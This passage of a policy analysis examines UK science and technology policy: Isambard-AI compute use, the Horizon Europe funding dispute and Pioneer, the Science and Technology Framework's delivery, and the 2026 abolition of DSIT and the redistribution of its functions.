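The AI Research Resource has done much better. Olson (2026) reports in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that its Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in July 2025, cost £225 million and contains about 5,500 Nvidia chips. It runs at more than 90% of capacity, and researchers and companies with approved projects use it for free. About three quarters of its time goes to academic research, including work on personalised cancer vaccines and a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. The rest goes to companies, mostly small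 and medium-sized ones.

Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, summarised an official evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, published in November 2026. London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for a government project and counted 414 projects from 43 universities. About two fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, though people who receive free computing time have good reason to praise it. The heavy use suggests that the need was real.

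Britain's position is already slipping again. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th on the Top500 in the year to November 2026, and Dawn, the smaller Cambridge machine, fell from 92nd to 117th. London Economics found that capacity had met demand in the period it studied, but with early signs of strain.

In a companion study, the consultancy Technopolis estimated that British demand for AI compute would grow roughly thirtyfold by 2031, from between 33 and 40 billion chip-hours a year to 1.1 trillion. It also estimated that national facilities met about 15% of current demand. That share is hard to reconcile with the total, because Isambard-AI's 5,500 chips, even running without a break, would supply about 48 million hours a year, less than 0.2% of the lower figure for current demand. Either the total is much too high or the 15% measures something other than hours, such as the share of users. The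 thirtyfold forecast is therefore a weak basis for deciding how many more machines to buy.

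## Did the strategy deliver, and was a separate department the right tool?

### The £1.6 billion that went back to the Treasury

On 21 February 2023 the government published spending figures showing that BEIS had returned £1.6 billion from the research budget to the Treasury, according to Times Higher Education's *UK government's £1.6 billion Horizon clawback 'breaks R&D pledge'* (2023). The Framework appeared two weeks later with £370 million of new funding.

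The government had provisionally set aside £2.35 billion for joining Horizon Europe, but Britain was still outside the programme and had no fees to pay. Jasi reports in *Research community doubts UK's 'science superpower' ambition* that ministers kept nearly £500 million for other research, plus money to guarantee British applicants' Horizon grants. By subtraction, the guarantee came to about £250 million. BEIS returned the rest.

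Sarah Main, who ran the Campaign for Science and Engineering, objected that ministers had repeatedly promised to spend the Horizon money on R&D. The £370 million covered about 23% of the loss, and her colleague Rathbone (2023), in *The Science and Technology Framework*, wrote that it was "not close to replacing" the lost money.

Freeman answered for the new department on 10 March, in Parallel Parliament's *Science* (2023). He said that delays in joining the EU programmes had caused the underspend, that departments usually return such money, and that the government would pay for membership once Britain's position was clear. He also repeated a pledge to invest £20 billion a year in R&D by 2024/25, 30% more in cash terms than in 2021/22.

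He was right about the accounting, but Main's complaint was about a broken promise. When an MP asked whether the money still allocated to Horizon included the returned £1.6 billion, Freeman replied, without saying yes or no, that Pioneer, the British alternative, would get up to £14.6 billion by 2027/28, the same sum the government had originally set aside for Horizon (Parallel Parliament's *Horizon Europe* (2023)). Still, the £1.6 billion was one year's unspent money, not a permanent cut, and the government did pay for Horizon when Britain rejoined.

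The evidence suggests that ministers allocated about the £20 billion they had pledged, but it does not show that departments spent it. In February 2024 DSIT still described the sum as a plan for the coming financial year. In December 2024 Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, put the science budget at £20.4 billion, and a year later Freeman told the same committee he was proud to have got funding to £20 billion a year. These figures are budgets, and departments do not always spend their budgets, as the £1.6 billion had just shown.

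The pledge was also smaller than the £22 billion a year the government had promised in its 2020 Budget. Baroness Brown, who chaired the Lords science committee, warned in a June 2023 debate that double-digit inflation would absorb most of the increase (Parallel Parliament (2023)).

Britain met its other R&D target, total spending of 2.4% of GDP by 2027, only because the Office for National Statistics revised its estimate up from 1.7%. Brown welcomed the government's statement that the higher figure did not weaken the case for more investment, and asked for a new target. She thought a science superpower should spend more than the average rich country.

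### Horizon Europe and "Plan B"

The money was only part of the Horizon dispute. The Lords committee had said in August 2022 that Britain could not reproduce the benefits of international collaboration at home. Seven months later, Rathbone found nothing about joining Horizon in the Framework's strand on international opportunities, which he called "a huge gap". By then the main obstacle had gone. Britain had negotiated membership in its 2020 Brexit deal, but the EU held it up because the UK was trying to override the agreed trade rules for Northern Ireland. The two sides settled the trade dispute with the Windsor Framework on 27 February 2023, a week before the science plan came out.

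After the deal, Freeman defended his record in *Maximising the opportunities for science and innovation*. He wrote that leaving the EU's scientific programmes had always been a "red line" for him. He recalled being appalled, on becoming science minister in 2021, to find Horizon "weaponised" in the Northern Ireland dispute, and surprised that there was no fallback. He said he called his own scheme Plan B to remind everyone that Plan A was to rejoin Horizon.

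Freeman designed Pioneer, as Plan B became known, around what he saw as the weaknesses of each part of Horizon:

- Horizon's grants for leading researchers were essential. More than 120 professors in Britain held them and might have had to move to Europe, so Britain needed a large fellowship programme of its own.
- Its industrial funding suited France and Germany, which he said had perhaps 50 to 100 big engineering companies each. Britain had Rolls-Royce and hundreds of small firms.
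- Its innovation funding involved too much form-filling for small companies. Pioneer would instead try to attract private money into fields such as agricultural technology, space and fusion.

He also thought Britain spent too little on research with the rest of the world. The R&D budget was £52 billion over three years, of which about £7 billion would go to Horizon and only £0.5 billion to work beyond Europe. While the talks continued, he negotiated research agreements with Switzerland, Israel and Japan.

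These criticisms of Horizon were reasonable, but they did not show that a national scheme could replace it. Researchers valued the European competition and the partners that came with it, and Britain could not supply either alone. Freeman's case for Pioneer is stronger as a fallback, since British scientists needed some source of money if the talks failed.

Freeman complained that Pioneer could have started in early 2022, but that the Treasury "was not prepared to sign off" as quickly as he wished. If he was right, the delay helped create the underspend that the Treasury took back a year later. But this is only his account. The government did not publish Pioneer's prospectus until April 2023, and a full launch in early 2022 might have made it harder to return to Horizon, the option he preferred.

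Britain and the EU reached their deal in September 2023, and membership began in January 2024. Freeman emphasised a new cap that allowed British researchers to win back up to 108% of what the country paid in. He credited allies across Europe and the good relationship between Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The deal removed the critics' main objection, but by then Britain had missed three years of a seven-year programme.

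### From slogan to delivery

The Lords committee also found in its 2022 report that the phrase "science and tech superpower" had "no credible definition or underpinning", and Brown described a "plethora of strategies" with little follow-through. Ministers kept proposing the same reforms, such as changes to public procurement and R&D tax credits, without explaining why they would work this time. The committee wanted measurable targets, a plan for meeting them and clear accountability. It also suggested an independent body to monitor progress.

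In the June 2023 debate, Brown judged that the government had met some of these requests. She welcomed DSIT and a secretary of state for science, and said the Framework "substantially builds on and defines" the ambition, although not all of its goals were measurable. She was still waiting for the action plans the government had promised for every strand by that summer.

She doubted that Britain could afford to compete in so many areas. For example, the government had offered the semiconductor industry up to £1 billion over a decade, compared with $52 billion in America and about €43 billion in the EU. Robert Winston, a fertility scientist on her committee, called the word "superpower" disastrous and said ordinary laboratory scientists were horrified by it.

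The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its progress report in February 2024, a little over a month after its deadline. The department said it had developed action plans for all ten strands and was "ensuring comprehensive delivery". The evidence was mainly a month-by-month list of funding announcements, strategies, international agreements and events, including London Tech Week, which had 40,000 participants. DSIT left evaluating the effects for later. The government never set up the independent monitor that the Lords had suggested as part of the Framework. A cabinet committee oversaw the plan, and DSIT reported on its own work.

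Some entries were real results. Britain had rejoined Horizon, passed the Online Safety Act, and set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and still operates, now as the AI Security Institute. Others were only promises. DSIT counted more than £1.5 billion of computing investment, but six months later Labour shelved £1.3 billion of such plans. Some figures could not have measured the Framework's success. The life sciences turnover of £108.1 billion, for instance, was for 2021–22, before the Framework existed.

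Private investment would have been the best test, since Freeman had argued that it separated a superpower from a powerhouse. DSIT said each public pound attracted two private ones, but this did not show whether the Framework had raised the ratio. Freeman later admitted he had tried to collect figures on private R&D by sector, place and department but "did not finish". In December 2024 Sarah Munby, DSIT's top official, said the department still lacked the figures by sector. A year later her successor, Emran Mian, said DSIT would judge UKRI partly on attracting three pounds of outside investment for every public pound in some key programmes. This measurable goal came more than two and a half years after the Framework.

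The priorities lasted better than the spending promises. Rathbone had pointed out that earlier governments chose "eight great technologies" and then seven others, without sticking to either list. Labour kept all five of the Framework's critical technologies in April 2025, renaming only future telecommunications. But techUK's *DSIT publishes its updated Science and Tech Framework* (2025) found less detail in the new version and called it a statement of strategic thinking rather than new policy. It also said that the government had not yet fully carried out some proposals, including using new procurement law to support emerging technologies. Keeping the same priorities gave companies and researchers some stability, which is useful when research takes a decade. The growth Freeman wanted depended on that stability, but stability alone did not amount to growth.

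### The end of DSIT

Downing Street confirmed on 20 July 2026 that DSIT would close. Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported that Michelle Donelan's latest successor, Liz Kendall, had left the government along with the science minister, Patrick Vallance, and that Jonathan Reynolds had become Secretary of State for an enlarged business department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* and City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'* explain where DSIT's main functions went.

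| New home | Functions from DSIT |
|---|---|
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) | Science and innovation policy, UKRI, the Sovereign AI Fund |
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, the AI Security Institute |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Telecoms, online safety, the Government Digital Service |

Kanishka Narayan, formerly DSIT's AI minister, now attends cabinet and works across BIST and the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is meant to drive the overall strategy. The government argued that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belonged in the departments where they could do most for growth.

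Dunlop argued against the change for the Institute for Government. She thought DSIT was a rare example of a well-planned reorganisation, because it brought related policies together and gave them a clear political priority. It could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital services. Under the change, Narayan would depend on two departments, and the Government Digital Service and its AI incubator would sit in a third. Such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included, and DSIT had only just got through its own.

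Dunlop conceded that DSIT had at first struggled to influence other departments. Freeman had noticed the same weakness from inside. In December 2025 he said that a cabinet-level science council, apparently the committee that oversaw the Framework, had become "a bit of a talking shop". Dunlop proposed giving DSIT stronger backing, which would have been cheaper than abolishing it. A bigger department would not obviously solve the problem either, because £27.5 billion of the £86 billion that the government had planned for R&D over four years was in the budgets of other departments, including defence and health.

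The new arrangement also separates science from digital policy again, a division that David Willetts had credited DSIT with ending. Universities stay with the Department for Education.

Supporters of the change wanted science closer to business. Greg Clark, a former science minister, said government had "too many silos". According to Times Higher Education, Diana Beech, who had advised ministers at DSIT, thought researchers there had become too comfortable arguing their case to people who already agreed with them. Science had some protection in the merger because DSIT's annual budget was £14 billion and the business department's was £4 billion.

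University leaders were less consistent. Before the announcement, Adam Tickell, Birmingham's vice-chancellor, feared becoming "a small cog" in a large business department, according to Times Higher Education's *Editor's note* (2026). After Downing Street confirmed the merger, the Russell Group of leading research universities welcomed it. Universities have to work with whichever ministers are in charge, so a public welcome after the decision is little evidence of whether it was right.

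### "Focused on Google"

Freeman welcomed the end of DSIT. He told Times Higher Education that every part of government should use research, including in economic and foreign policy, instead of leaving it to "an AI deep-tech department focused on Google". He hoped BIST would do more for clusters such as satellite manufacturing in Glasgow, semiconductors in south Wales and agricultural technology in Norwich.

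Freeman had been building up to this for nineteen months on the Commons science committee. In December 2024 he asked Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State, whether DSIT's new focus on digital government meant another department would now turn research into growth, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). Labour had just moved the government's digital services into DSIT. Munby replied that the department's responsibilities for growth had not shrunk.

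A year later, Freeman criticised the department's priorities, which Kendall had told the committee were growth, modern public services, and online safety and skills. He counted "two digital out of three" and said DSIT looked like "the AI deep tech Department" rather than the research department (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025)). Kendall said she understood why he thought so, but pointed to the government's plan for life sciences and its doubling of investment in critical technologies, including engineering biology and quantum.

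On 8 July 2026, twelve days before the closure, he said the department had become "very AI-focused" and felt "very London-focused", leaving some regional clusters behind. Kendall rejected this, citing a recent visit to a materials chemistry cluster in Liverpool. Mian added that AI and universities were not rivals, because much of Britain's strength in AI came from its universities (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026)).

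Freeman had a point about ministers' attention. When Kendall was asked that day for her proudest achievements, she began with a £500 million fund for British AI companies and a £1.1 billion AI hardware plan, followed by a social media ban for under-16s and her work for women in science and technology. But the department's budget covered much more than AI. Of the £58.5 billion that DSIT was to spend on R&D over four years, £38.6 billion was for UKRI, which funds every discipline, including AI, and £8.7 billion was for EU programmes such as Horizon. Freeman did not mention Google in these three exchanges with ministers, and he gave no example of its influence in his quoted remark.

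He also had interests in some of the fields he thought DSIT was neglecting. At the July hearing he declared that he advised a quantum investment fund, a quantum biology charity and a group raising money for British clusters. But he had championed clusters long before.

Freeman's view of the purpose of science policy had not changed. In 2022 and early 2023 he wanted industrial investment, regional clusters and a science minister in the cabinet, and BIST could in principle provide all three. In his question of July 2022, he had asked for a cabinet minister, not a separate department. BIST also resembles BEIS, which combined business and research when he was science minister there.

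Freeman did change his mind about the department itself. In February 2023 he was honoured to join DSIT, and as late as December 2024 he was pressing it to keep the lead on turning research into growth. He says this is because DSIT had changed, and Labour's expansion of its digital work supports his explanation. But DSIT had been responsible for AI and digital policy from the start. He raised no public objection then, and defended the government's approach to AI.

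### The successor departments in late 2026

The handover began with confusion. Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026) reported Onwurah's concern that the receiving departments might lack the capacity to give DSIT's work enough attention. In early August, her committee asked the government to explain what the closure meant in practice, according to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). A peer had already warned in the House of Lords that "12 months is an eternity in AI".

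By September BIST's direction on science was clearer. Chris McDonald, the new science minister, told university leaders that Burnham wanted to put "science in the service of industry" (Salmon, 2026, *Chris McDonald sets out the government's innovation priorities*). McDonald promised to build on Vallance's work and give research clearer direction from government, with priorities including defence, public services and reindustrialisation. He wanted British companies to exploit more British discoveries at home, as Freeman had argued for years. He also called competitions for research grants "a value-destroying activity", and UKRI planned larger, longer-term investments in its priority programmes.

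Burnham has since adopted Freeman's language too. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's website lists an analysis of Burnham's speech on making the UK an "innovation nation".
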